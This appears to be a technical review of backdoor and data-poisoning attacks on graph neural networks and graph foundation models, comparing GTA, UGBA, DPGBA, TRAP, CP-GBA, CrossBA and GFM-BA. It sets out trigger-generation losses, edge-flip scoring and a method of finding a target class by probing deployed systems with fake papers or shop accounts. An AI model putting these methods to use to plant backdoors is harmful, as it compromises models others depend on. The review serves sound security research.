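| Dataset | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40% | 51% | 45% | 78% | 22 points |
| Twitter | 19% | 24% | 28% | 82% | 49 points |
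| COLLAB | 25% | 52% | 37% | 75% | 11 points |

On Bitcoin, adding the trigger to test graphs raises the rate by 11 points on a clean model, and poisoning the training data raises it by 5 points when the test graphs have no trigger. The full attack reaches 78%, which is 22 points more than the 56% it would reach if the two effects added up. Those 22 points are the best estimate of how much depends on the model having learned to recognise the trigger.

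The main experiments on GTA, UGBA and DPGBA do not include this control, although it matters more for their triggers than for random ones. Dai and colleagues come closest by comparing UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that add nodes to a graph. They tested the attacks on three GNNs that had some protection.

| Dataset and victim | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, GCN with pruned edges | 77.0% | 77.2% | 99.9% |
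| Flickr, RobustGCN | 78.6% | 78.6% | 99.2% |
| Flickr, GNNGuard | 55.7% | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| OGB-arxiv, GCN with pruned edges | 66.2% | 66.3% | 94.1% |
| OGB-arxiv, RobustGCN | 73.9% | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard | 42.3% | 42.6% | 96.9% |

An attacker who poisons nothing can thus succeed about two thirds to three quarters of the time against some of these models. But TDGIA and AGIA add nodes of their own design, so the figures don't show how UGBA's triggers would do on a clean model. Those triggers might do very well on Cora, where GTA and UGBA still succeeded every time after Liu and colleagues had removed the triggers from the training data. The attack in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* depends on weaknesses that a clean model already has, since it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

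For image classifiers, *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) does report the control. The attacker uses a surrogate model to compute a small change that pushes each image towards the target class, and poisons 1% of the training data this way. The victim is always a PreResNet18, a standard image model.

| Surrogate | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model |
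|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |

Poisoning raised the attack success rate by 34 points on average, but by only 21 when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, because those triggers already fooled a clean model three quarters of the time. Graph studies often use a GCN as both surrogate and victim. If graphs behave like images, evasion may contribute most to the highest success rates in these studies.

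### When the attacker cannot change labels

The remaining explanation is that a trigger works by outweighing its target's other neighbours. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) tests this with an attacker who cannot change labels and can attach triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class. The victim model can classify those nodes correctly from their own features and neighbours, so it can fit the data without learning the trigger. In attacks that do change labels, the trigger is often the only thing that explains the false label.

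They ran GTA, UGBA and DPGBA under this restriction, along with ERBA, which uses random graphs as triggers. For each poisoned node on Cora, they found the three nodes that mattered most to the model's prediction and counted how many belonged to the trigger. The success rates in the table are for a GCN victim.

| Attack | Trigger's share of the three most important nodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
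| ERBA | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| GTA | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| DPGBA | 33.8% | 59.6% |
| UGBA | 42.4% | 68.3% |

The attacks rank in the same order on both measures, which we would expect if a trigger has to outweigh the clean neighbours. But this is weak evidence of cause, because there are only four attacks and they differ in many other ways. All of them except ERBA compute a trigger for each node, so adapting a trigger is not enough to make a model attend to it.

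Zhang, Ma and Dai also prove an upper limit on the probability that a model assigns a triggered node to the target class:

$$P \leq \exp\left(-\frac{k\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma\right)^2 \|W\mu_t - W\mu_v\|^2}{2dS^2\|W\|^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the $k$ most important neighbours and must be below one half. The vectors $\mu_t$ and $\mu_v$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class, $W$ holds the model's weights, $d$ is the number of features, and $S$ is the largest size a feature can have. The limit falls as $\gamma$ falls, which matches the argument, but it is too loose to explain the results. Two class averages can differ by at most $2S$ in each feature, so the limit can never be lower than $\exp(-2k(\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma)^2)$. Among the five most important nodes, GTA's share was 22.6% and UGBA's was 44.3%. The limit on the success rate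 is therefore at least 47% for GTA and 97% for UGBA, well above what they achieved.

Poisoning more nodes hardly raised the success rate. When Zhang, Ma and Dai increased the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed from 100 to 300, UGBA's success rate went from 71.1% to 71.5% and GTA's from 38.4% to 38.7%. The benefit of poisoning may already have levelled off at 100 nodes. But an evasion attack would also have a success rate that doesn't depend on the number of poisoned nodes, and only the clean-model control could distinguish between these explanations.

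Their own attack, BA-Logic, tries to make the trigger important directly. It poisons the target-class nodes that a clean GCN is least sure about, so that the trigger competes with weaker evidence. It also adds a term to the generator's loss. The importance $I$ of a node is the length of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to that node's features, and the loss for each target is

$$\max\big(0,\ T - (I_{\text{trigger}} - I_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

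where the two importances are sums over the trigger's nodes and the clean nodes around the target. If the margin $T$ is 0.5, the trigger's importance is 0.3 and the clean nodes' is 0.6, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero once the trigger leads by 0.5. Without a margin, the generator could keep raising the gradients indefinitely, which would damage the victim's accuracy.

This loss depends on the model being nonlinear. In a linear model that averages a node's neighbours, every neighbour has the same gradient whatever its features, so a generator could not make its trigger more important by changing the trigger's features.

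BA-Logic succeeded between 94.9% and 100% of the time across four datasets and three victim architectures, while none of the six other attacks exceeded 72%. Removing the importance loss greatly lowered its success rate on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Graphs whose nodes have more neighbours needed a larger $T$, which fits the explanation, because the trigger has to outweigh more neighbours.

These results are good evidence that importance matters, but weaker evidence that adaptation does. Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that the trigger should depend on its target because it has to outweigh the influence of that node's surroundings. However, their generator receives only the target's own features, so it has no information about how many neighbours the trigger has to outweigh. Their main ablations all keep the generator, and none uses a single fixed trigger trained with the same importance loss.

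## How much must the attacker know about the victim's model and data?

Researchers often sum up an attacker's knowledge in a single label, but these labels vary in meaning between papers. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* calls its attack "black-box", although the attacker can see the training data. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who changes the model's weights. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, a "gray-box" attacker sees part of the training data but doesn't know the model's architecture or weights.

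### Knowledge and control

An attacker might know the victim's training data, labels, model architecture, weights, or learning method (for example, whether the model learns directly from labels or first learns embeddings without them). If the victim reuses a pretrained encoder, the attacker might also know the data for the downstream task and the classifier the victim adds. The attacker might also submit inputs to the deployed model and observe its predictions.

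How much an attacker knows can differ from how much they control. On OGB-arxiv, the UGBA attacker can read a training graph of about 135,000 nodes but can poison only 160 of them. In GTA's version for graph classification, the attacker may see only 1% of the downstream data but sets every weight in the encoder. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), an attacker who supplies the finished model fully knows how it works. An attacker who only poisons data has to guess the model's architecture and weights.

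Two attacks in the table target graph foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant for many tasks. They are GFM-BA, from *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, and the attack from *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026).

| Attack | Knows | Does not know | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Some training graphs and their labels | Architecture, weights | Those graphs and labels |
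| GTA, graph classification | Encoder's architecture and weights, a sample of labelled downstream data | Downstream classifier, fine-tuning method | Encoder's weights |
| GTA, node classification | Whole graph, complete classifier | | Model's weights, a region of the graph |
| TRAP | Training graphs and labels | Architecture, weights | A small share of the graphs and their labels |
| UGBA and DPGBA | Training graph and labels | Architecture, weights | Triggers and labels for a limited number of nodes |
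| CP-GBA | Part of the training data and labels | Architecture, weights, learning method | Triggers and labels for a limited number of nodes |
| GFM-BA | Pretrained encoder | Downstream data and classifier | Triggers, but not the encoder's weights |
| *Trojaning the Alignment* | A public graph with text attached to its nodes, the text encoder | Graph encoder's architecture and weights, training gradients, prediction interface | Part of the graph and its text, a prompt added to the text encoder |

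TRAP and CP-GBA are the attacks from *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* and the cross-paradigm paper.

None of the attacks in the table relies on feedback from the deployed model, though a real attacker would often get some. For example, a fraudster who submits a transaction learns whether it went through. The experiments may use a little more information than the table shows, because Dai and colleagues tuned every attack's settings on a validation set. A real attacker could do that only by measuring success on a surrogate, because the victim's model doesn't exist yet.

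"Model-agnostic" therefore has several meanings. Xi and colleagues call GTA agnostic to the downstream model because the attacker doesn't know the classifier, but the attacker still controls the encoder that feeds it. In their version for node classification, the attack isn't model-agnostic even in this sense, because the attacker has the complete classifier. In UGBA, DPGBA and TRAP, the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, but trains a surrogate on labels and relies on the victim's model also learning from labels. CP-GBA requires neither knowledge of the architecture nor a victim model that learns from labels.

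### An unknown classifier

Xi and colleagues tested GTA with three downstream classifiers other than the usual fully connected layer. Naive Bayes weighs each number in the embedding separately, a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The encoder was a public GCN pretrained on the ChEMBL collection of molecules and reused on Toxicant, and the attacker had 1% of the Toxicant data. The table also includes the two baselines, which use optimised fixed triggers.

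| Classifier | Complete subgraph, shared features | Fixed, edges and features optimised | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| Random forest | 85.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 82.7% | 89.3% | 94.0% |

GTA worked with all four classifiers, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points with the three alternatives. The benefit of adapting the trigger varied much more between classifiers. GTA beat the better fixed trigger by 10.4 points with a fully connected layer but by only 2.1 points with a random forest.

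Xi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the simplicity of most downstream classifiers. GTA moves a triggered graph's embedding close to those of the target class. This also brings the predictions close together if the classifier is what Xi and colleagues call pseudo-linear, meaning that distances between its outputs are proportional to distances between embeddings.

Decision trees don't meet this condition, because each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold. Suppose the target class has embeddings near 4 on some coordinate, and a tree assigns everything above 3.9 to that class. A triggered graph at 3.8 is close to the target class, but the tree assigns it to a different one. This may be why GTA did worst with the two tree-based classifiers, although it still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

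The experiment may have changed the fine-tuning as well as the classifier. By default, the user trains the encoder together with the fully connected layer. Naive Bayes and decision trees don't pass gradients back to an encoder, so in those tests the encoder probably kept the attacker's weights. That would make the attack easier and could partly explain GTA's high success rate with naive Bayes.

GTA also needs very little downstream data. With four molecules, or 0.2% of the AIDS dataset, and the same public encoder, it succeeded 94.4% of the time. But the attack loss needs at least one molecule from the target class. That class makes up a fifth of the dataset, so four molecules chosen at random would include none from it about 41% of the time, and the attacker may have to choose the sample deliberately.

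### An unknown architecture

Dai et al. and Zhang, Lin et al. each trained their triggers on a two-layer GCN, then attacked a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network. The table adds to the earlier results for Cora and Flickr. The figures for GTA and UGBA come from Dai et al.

| Attack and dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | Graph attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Pubmed | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
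| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 75.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 96.3% | 96.0% | 100% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 98.8% | 91.0% | 100% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 97.7% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 92.3% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 98.8% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 95.6% | 94.2% | 95.4% |

DPGBA never lost more than four points when the victim used a different architecture from the surrogate. UGBA did better against the graph attention network than against the GCN on three of its four datasets. Knowing the victim's architecture would apparently help little in either attack. A direct test would be to train a second set of triggers on a surrogate that matches the victim and compare the results.

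GTA's results are less regular. On OGB-arxiv it did 19 points better against the graph attention network than against the GCN it had trained on, and 20 points worse against GraphSAGE. But when Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a larger budget, GraphSAGE was the easiest of the three to attack. Both papers report exactly the same result for the graph attention network, so the later one may have reused it, as with Flickr.

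All three architectures also combine neighbours' vectors by some form of average. A Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) adds them up instead, so a trigger's effect doesn't shrink in the same way when a node has more neighbours. The experiments on TRAP included GIN.

### TRAP: edge changes designed to transfer

TRAP attacks graph classifiers by adding and deleting edges. The attacker computes these changes for each graph, so the triggers are adaptive even though TRAP has no trigger generator.

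1. The attacker picks random training graphs from outside the target class and changes their labels to that class.
2. The attacker trains a GCN as a surrogate. It generally still assigns the chosen graphs to their true classes.
3. For each pair of nodes in a chosen graph, the attacker computes how the surrogate's loss for the target class would respond to a stronger edge between them.
4. The attacker makes the few changes that should lower this loss most, five by default, and releases the poisoned data.

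The score for changing the pair $(u, v)$ is

$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv}\,(2a_{uv} - 1)$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't, and $\nabla_{uv}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that entry. If an existing edge has a gradient of 0.4, deleting it should lower the loss by about 0.4, and its score is 0.4. If a missing edge has a gradient of −0.6, adding it should lower the loss by about 0.6, and its score is 0.6. An existing edge with a gradient of −0.3 scores −0.3, so the attacker leaves it alone.

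The attacker can attack a new graph later by repeating steps 3 and 4 on it with the same surrogate. The paper also describes a gradient that accounts for how the trigger would change the trained weights, but its algorithm uses a simpler gradient that treats the surrogate as fixed.

The paper tests TRAP on molecules, proteins, fingerprints and Windows programs, against SBA and a data-poisoning version of GTA. The surrogate has two layers, with 16 and 8 units. One set of victim models has the same layer sizes, and the other has 32 and 16 units. The table shows success rates averaged over the four datasets.

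| Victim | SBA, same size | SBA, larger | GTA, same size | GTA, larger | TRAP, same size | TRAP, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 49% | 40% | 54% | 61% | 81% | 77% |
| Graph attention network | 38% | 34% | 65% | 45% | 74% | 81% |
| GIN | 59% | 42% | 52% | 30% | 76% | 66% |
| GraphSAGE | 55% | 46% | 58% | 45% | 69% | 67% |

TRAP had the highest average against every victim. When the victims had larger layers, TRAP's overall average fell by 2 points, GTA's by 12 and SBA's by 10. The paper concludes that GTA is sensitive to the victim's structure. But SBA doesn't use a surrogate model, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim can't explain its decline. Most of GTA's decline may therefore come from something else about the larger models, such as how well they learn triggers in general.

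Poor transfer also can't explain GTA's worst result, an 11.8% success rate on the Windows programs, because the victim was a GCN with the same layer sizes as the surrogate. The poisoning version was evidently weak even without having to transfer. Xi and colleagues had reached 100% on Windows programs when the attacker controlled the encoder's weights.

The individual results are noisy. TRAP's success rates on three of the datasets are consistent with tests on 45, 54 and 58 graphs, so one graph changes a result by about two percentage points.

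According to the paper, TRAP transfers because adversarial changes that fool one model often fool others, and because different GNNs pass messages in broadly similar ways. Both reasons would also apply to an evasion attack. The results don't show how a clean model responds to TRAP's triggers, but the effect of the poisoning rate gives some evidence of a backdoor. On the molecule dataset, raising the rate from 1% to 7% increased attack success from about 60% to 96% on the GCN. On GIN, success was already about 95% at the lowest rate, so poisoning may have contributed much less there.

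### An unknown learning method

A victim who uses a public graph might not train on its labels in the usual way. In contrastive learning, the model first learns, without labels, to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same node. A classifier then learns from the labels, so the attacker's false labels can affect only this second stage. In prompt learning, the victim freezes a pretrained encoder, so poisoned data can't alter it, and trains a small addition to its input, called a prompt, usually along with a classifier.

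The cross-paradigm paper, from October 2025, tests whether triggers designed for ordinary supervised learning still work against contrastive and prompt learning. On Pubmed, GTA succeeded 88.8% of the time against a supervised GCN, 31.5% against the contrastive method GRACE, and 21.3% against the prompt-learning method GraphPrompt. Against GraphPrompt, UGBA reached 38.2% and DPGBA 19.6%. The measured success rate on this dataset could be around 20% even for a model with no backdoor, so GTA and DPGBA may have had no effect on GraphPrompt.

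CP-GBA, the paper's own attack, matches each node to the most similar trigger in a prepared pool, much as EUMC does. To build the pool, the attacker samples small subgraphs around nodes of the target class, clusters their embeddings and keeps one representative from each cluster.

The attacker then optimises the pool using prompt learning, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. In the inner loop, the attacker trains a prompt and a classifier on the poisoned graph. In the outer loop, the attacker holds these fixed and changes the triggers so that more nodes are classified as the target class, with a penalty like UGBA's for edges between dissimilar nodes. This is meant to give the triggers a prompt's ability to work across tasks.

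The full results are more mixed than those for Pubmed alone. The table gives average attack success rates for each learning method when the defender prunes dissimilar edges, a defence that both UGBA and CP-GBA are designed to survive.

| Dataset and attack | Supervised | Contrastive | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, UGBA | 69% | 49% | 22% |
| Cora, DPGBA | 72% | 13% | 59% |
| Cora, CP-GBA | 97% | 92% | 98% |
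| Facebook, UGBA | 80% | 95% | 56% |
| Facebook, DPGBA | 80% | 21% | 51% |
| Facebook, CP-GBA | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 58% | 76% | 74% |
| OGB-arxiv, CP-GBA | 87% | 93% | 94% |

UGBA and DPGBA transferred poorly on Cora, but on OGB-arxiv both did better with the unfamiliar learning methods than with supervised learning. The paper attributes their failures to simple generators that depend too heavily on the target node's features. The training losses or the triggers' features must also matter, because both attacks use the same kind of generator with the same input, yet on Facebook one succeeded 95% of the time against contrastive learning and the other 21%. One could test the paper's explanation by training a feature-based generator with prompt learning and comparing it with the pool.

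The paper's ablation doesn't identify the cause either. When the learning method used to optimise the pool changes from GraphPrompt to a supervised GCN, CP-GBA's success on Cora falls from 94.9% to 83.7%, but clean accuracy rises from 32.5% to 82.4%. The attacker's surrogate should have little effect on the victim's clean accuracy, so the victim's learning method probably changed as well.

CP-GBA's attacker also has an advantage because some victims use the same methods that the attacker used to train the surrogate's encoder (GRACE) and optimise the triggers (GraphPrompt). The prompt-learning victims' encoders are pretrained on Cora, as the surrogate's is. A stricter test would exclude victims that use any of the attacker's methods. The prompt-learning victims have a clean accuracy of only 28% to 44% before any attack, so a user might never deploy them.

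Some of the baseline figures are unreliable. The detailed results give GTA an average success rate of 100% on Pubmed across GRACE and another contrastive method, which can't be true if it succeeded 31.5% of the time against GRACE. Clean accuracy in that test was only 20%, so the model was probably putting almost every node in the target class. On Facebook, pruning raised UGBA's average success rate across all learning methods from 65% to 77%, although pruning should make the attack harder.

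The paper also offers a theoretical argument for transfer. It claims that a well-trained GNN can produce any embedding, so for every node some graph gives the embedding the attacker wants. It then treats this graph as the original plus a trigger. This doesn't follow, because the required graph might differ from the original by far more than a trigger's five or so nodes.

### Seeing only part of the graph

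UGBA and DPGBA train on the whole training graph, and the attacker knows which nodes have labels. An outsider may be able to collect only part of a social network and may not know which accounts the victim will label. CP-GBA's stated threat model gives the attacker only a small part of the training data, but its algorithm takes the original graph as input and optimises the triggers over the unlabelled training nodes. The paper lists attacks with very limited data as future work.

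An attacker who sees only a fragment of the graph could miss many of a node's neighbours. Since neighbours dilute a trigger's influence, the attacker would then overestimate the trigger's effect on the victim's model, especially for nodes at the edge of the fragment.

Other parts of these attacks may need less data. The generators in UGBA and DPGBA take only the target node's features, so they could still produce a trigger when its neighbours are hidden. An attacker could also estimate typical feature values and similarities from a sample. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* suggests that an attacker without access to the data can often synthesise some.

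GTA's results with a few molecules leave this question open, because each sampled molecule is a whole graph. For node classification, a suitable experiment would let the attacker collect one region of a network, train the generator on it and poison only nodes inside it. The victim would then train on the whole network, and the attacker would target nodes outside the region.

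## Can a backdoor in a pretrained graph model reach a task its author never saw?

An attacker who publishes a pretrained encoder may not know how others will use it. In experiments, triggers have still worked on tasks unknown to the attacker, but the attacker could choose the resulting class only by testing triggers on the finished model.

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* describes three obstacles. The attacker doesn't know the downstream task's labels in advance, so they can't choose a target class. The new graph may contain a different kind of data, and a trigger designed for online products may look out of place among scientific papers. A user may also train the encoder further on clean data (fine-tuning), which can erase the backdoor.

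### GTA on a public encoder

Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a GCN encoder that other researchers had released. It had been pretrained on 456,000 molecules from ChEMBL, with labels from 1,310 kinds of biochemical test. After the attacker altered the encoder's weights, a simulated user added a classifier and trained both on 40% of the AIDS or Toxicant molecules. The table compares the results with those for encoders that Xi and colleagues pretrained themselves, using AIDS molecules for the Toxicant task and Toxicant molecules for the AIDS task.

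| Downstream task | Attacker's share of the data | Success, own encoder | Success, public encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicant | 0.2% | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| Toxicant | 1% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Toxicant | 5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| AIDS | 0.2% | 91.4% | 94.4% |
| AIDS | 1% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| AIDS | 5% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest Toxicant sample, the attacker has about 21 molecules, of which only two or three would normally belong to the target class. The clean model's errors can't explain the attack's success rate. The model classifies 94.1% of molecules correctly, so even if every error put a molecule in the target class, only about 7% of the molecules from other classes would end up there.

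Xi and colleagues conclude that GTA is slightly more effective on the public encoder, and that models which transfer better to new tasks may be more vulnerable. The AIDS results fit this, but on Toxicant GTA was slightly less effective with the public encoder at every sample size. They illustrate their conclusion with a fixed trigger whose success rate rose from 86.1% to 94.1%, and attribute these figures to AIDS, but the detailed results show that they come from Toxicant.

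GTA's attacker can work without the user's classifier because simple classifiers tend to give similar embeddings similar scores. For a linear classifier, this follows from an inequality. If $w \cdot z + b$ is the margin by which the target class beats its rival for an embedding $z$, then two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ have margins that differ by at most

$$\|w\|\,\|z - z'\|$$

Suppose $w$ has length 2 and a clean graph from the target class has a margin of 3. A triggered graph at a distance of 1 from it has a margin of at least 1, so the classifier must also put it in the target class. At a distance of 2, the margin could be as low as −1, so the guarantee no longer holds. Fine-tuning the encoder can increase the distance, so the argument applies better to an unknown classifier than to an encoder that keeps changing. Xi and colleagues consider whether a more complex classifier would defend against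 GTA, but note that people often reuse encoders because they have too little data to train a complex model.

GTA thus works against a classifier the attacker doesn't know and, in these experiments, survives fine-tuning. It doesn't work on a task the attacker has never seen, because computing the attack loss requires labelled molecules from that task. The pretraining and downstream data were also similar, since both were collections of molecules.

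### A trigger that provides its own target

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for labels. In CrossBA, the attacker optimises one fixed trigger together with the encoder, so that every graph carrying the trigger gets roughly the same embedding as the trigger alone. Any downstream classifier has to assign that embedding to some class, so all triggered graphs should end up in the same class.

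Let $g$ be the trigger and $f_\theta$ the tampered encoder. The main loss for each pretraining graph $G$ is

$$-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(G \oplus g),\, f_\theta(g)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(G \oplus g),\, f_\theta(G)\big)$$

The first term pulls the triggered graph's embedding towards the trigger's, and the second pushes it away from the clean graph's. If training changes the two similarities from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls from 0.6 to −0.7 when $\lambda$ is 1. Other terms keep the encoder useful on clean graphs and keep the trigger's features close to those of the nodes it attaches to. In the main experiments, the trigger has three nodes, all connected to one another, and the attacker optimises only their features. Lyu and colleagues tried other trigger sizes, and the success rate stayed above 80%.

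Lyu and colleagues tested reuse across different kinds of data by pretraining on Amazon photography products and then classifying scientific papers in Cora and CiteSeer. The CrossBA attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time with every combination of encoder and learning method they tried. In these tests, users froze the encoder instead of fine-tuning it, and trained only a prompt and a small classifier.

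The success rate here counts triggered inputs that the model assigns to whichever class matches the trigger's embedding. A high rate may be useless to an attacker with a specific goal. In fraud detection, the model might label every triggered transaction "illicit", and the attacker would find out only after someone had deployed it.

Lyu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the transfer. A prompt makes downstream graphs resemble the pretraining graphs in embedding space, which helps the model on its new task and, by the same route, helps the backdoor. They prove an upper limit on the downstream loss that includes the term

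$$2\sqrt{2\sqrt{k}\,(k-1)L\mu - \bar{s}}$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes in a graph, $L$ limits how fast the encoder's output can change, $\mu$ limits the size of the features, and $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity that the prompt improves. With $k = 15$ and $L$ and $\mu$ both 1, raising $\bar{s}$ from 0 to 1 lowers this term only from about 20.8 to 20.7. The formula shows the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to explain a success rate near 100%.

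### How GFM-BA finds the wanted class

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) presents GFM-BA, an attack that prepares many possible target embeddings instead of one. The attacker picks 500 embeddings of real pretraining nodes as prototypes and trains a generator that can push any node's embedding towards any of them. Later, the attacker finds out which prototypes lead to the wanted class.

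The attacker spreads the prototypes out with farthest-point sampling, which starts with any embedding and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. If the embeddings lie at 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 20 on a line and the method starts at 0, it picks 20 and then 10, so the three picks cover all three groups.

The method is certain to cover all the classes in the data if they are compact and far apart. Suppose every embedding lies within a distance $\rho$ of its class centre, and the centres are at least $\Delta$ apart. An embedding from a class already covered is at most $2\rho$ from a chosen one, while an embedding from a new class is at least $\Delta - 2\rho$ from all of them. If $\Delta > 4\rho$, each pick therefore comes from a new class until none is left. Real embeddings rarely meet this condition, which is a reason to choose 500 prototypes rather than ten. The guarantee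 also applies only to the pretraining classes. For the downstream classes, the paper assumes, as does earlier work on these models, that the pretraining data contain knowledge relevant to the new task.

The generator is an MLP that takes the target node's features $x_i$ and a prototype $e_j$, joined into one vector, and outputs the features of the trigger nodes. The attacker trains it to minimise

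$$L_{\text{eff}} + \alpha L_{\text{ste}} + \beta L_{\text{per}}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1. $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the negative cosine similarity between the triggered node's embedding and the prototype, and $L_{\text{ste}}$ is the negative cosine similarity between the trigger's features and the target's. $L_{\text{per}}$ is meant to protect the attack against fine-tuning.

For this last term, the attacker has to guess which weights a user's fine-tuning will change most:

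1. The attacker blends pairs of pretraining graphs to imitate unfamiliar data.
2. For each weight, the attacker estimates how much the pretraining loss on the blended graphs would change if the weight were zero, and treats the weights with the largest effect as sensitive.
3. The attacker makes five copies of the encoder and randomly changes the sensitive weights in each, typically by about 10%.
4. $L_{\text{per}}$ is the mean of $L_{\text{eff}}$ over the five copies plus its variance.

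Adding the variance to the mean loss favours triggers that work equally well on all the copies. With two copies, losses of −0.8 and −0.8 give a total of −0.80, while losses of −1.0 and −0.6 have the same mean but give a higher total of −0.76. In a preliminary test, the researchers pretrained a GCN on four datasets and fine-tuned it on Cora. Most weights hardly changed, so a trigger that relies on those weights should keep working.

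The attacker can train the generator without feedback from a user's model, but needs feedback to choose a class. To get it, the attacker attaches triggers for different prototypes and observes the results. The paper suggests publishing dummy papers that cite a target paper and then checking a public ranking, or creating fake accounts in an online shop and watching its recommendations.

The paper says this takes a few trial queries but gives no count. If the 500 prototypes were spread evenly over seven classes, an attacker trying them in random order would need about seven attempts on average to reach a particular class. If only five prototypes led to that class, the average would be about 84. Each attempt can leave behind a fake paper or account, so searching for a rare class could leave many of them.

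### CrossBA and GFM-BA on unseen datasets

The GFM-BA experiments use three graph foundation models (GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGPT), each pretrained on four datasets and then adapted to a fifth with five labelled nodes per class. The table gives averages over the three models. In the "any class" columns, the attack succeeds if the model assigns triggered nodes to one consistent class, and in the "chosen class" columns, it must assign them to the class the attacker wants.

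| Dataset | Classes | CrossBA, any class | GFM-BA, any class | CrossBA, chosen class | GFM-BA, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 96.8% | 100% | 13.8% | 95.7% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 97.5% | 100% | 16.2% | 96.2% |
| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Photo | 8 | 84.5% | 97.2% | 10.6% | 94.0% |
| Computers | 10 | 84.6% | 97.9% | 8.5% | 90.6% |

A CrossBA trigger always leads to the same class, so its rate for a chosen class, averaged over every possible target class, is its rate for any class divided by the number of classes. The large gap in the last two columns therefore comes from having 500 destinations and being able to test them. An attacker could presumably train and test several CrossBA triggers too, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

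Adapting the trigger matters more when a defender prunes edges between dissimilar nodes. When edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1 were pruned, average success for any class fell from 93% to 60% for CrossBA and from 99% to 92% for GFM-BA. CrossBA's trigger features come from the pretraining data, so they may match nothing in the new graph, while GFM-BA computes new ones from each target. In an ablation on Photo and Computers, replacing GFM-BA's generator with one static trigger made the attack less successful under pruning. The ablation is direct evidence that adaptation helps a backdoor work on different data, at least against this defence.

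GFM-BA also has a practical advantage in clean accuracy, which does not drop because the attacker does not change the encoder. MDGPT's accuracy on Cora was 60.9% under GFM-BA and 42.4% under CrossBA, a difference large enough for a user to notice.

### Is GFM-BA a backdoor attack?

GFM-BA is an evasion attack with a reusable generator rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The attacker only learns how to produce inputs that mislead the encoder, so comparing the victim's encoder with a clean copy would show no difference.

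CrossBA fits the definition of a backdoor better than GFM-BA does, because CrossBA's attacker alters the encoder. The GFM-BA paper says that CrossBA degenerates into an evasion attack because its attacker can't control the class. The same paper says that GFM-BA activates a "latent backdoor" already present in the encoder, but every model that someone can fool with an altered input has a weakness of this kind, so the phrase would turn all evasion attacks into backdoors.

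The paper assumes an attacker who controls pretraining and publishes the model. But the attack doesn't change the model's weights, so someone else could use it against an honest developer's public encoder if they had suitable graphs on which to train the generator. Downloading the model from a trusted source or inspecting its weights for tampering would not protect against this.

An attacker can also leave the encoder clean and plant a backdoor in another component. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker publishes a tampered graph prompt and a small classifier for use with a trusted encoder. Attackers train both on a private poisoned graph, so they can poison as many nodes as they want. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) also assumes a malicious publisher of prompts, for foundation models that work with text. Both attackers know the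 downstream task and its data, which makes their problem easier than GFM-BA's.

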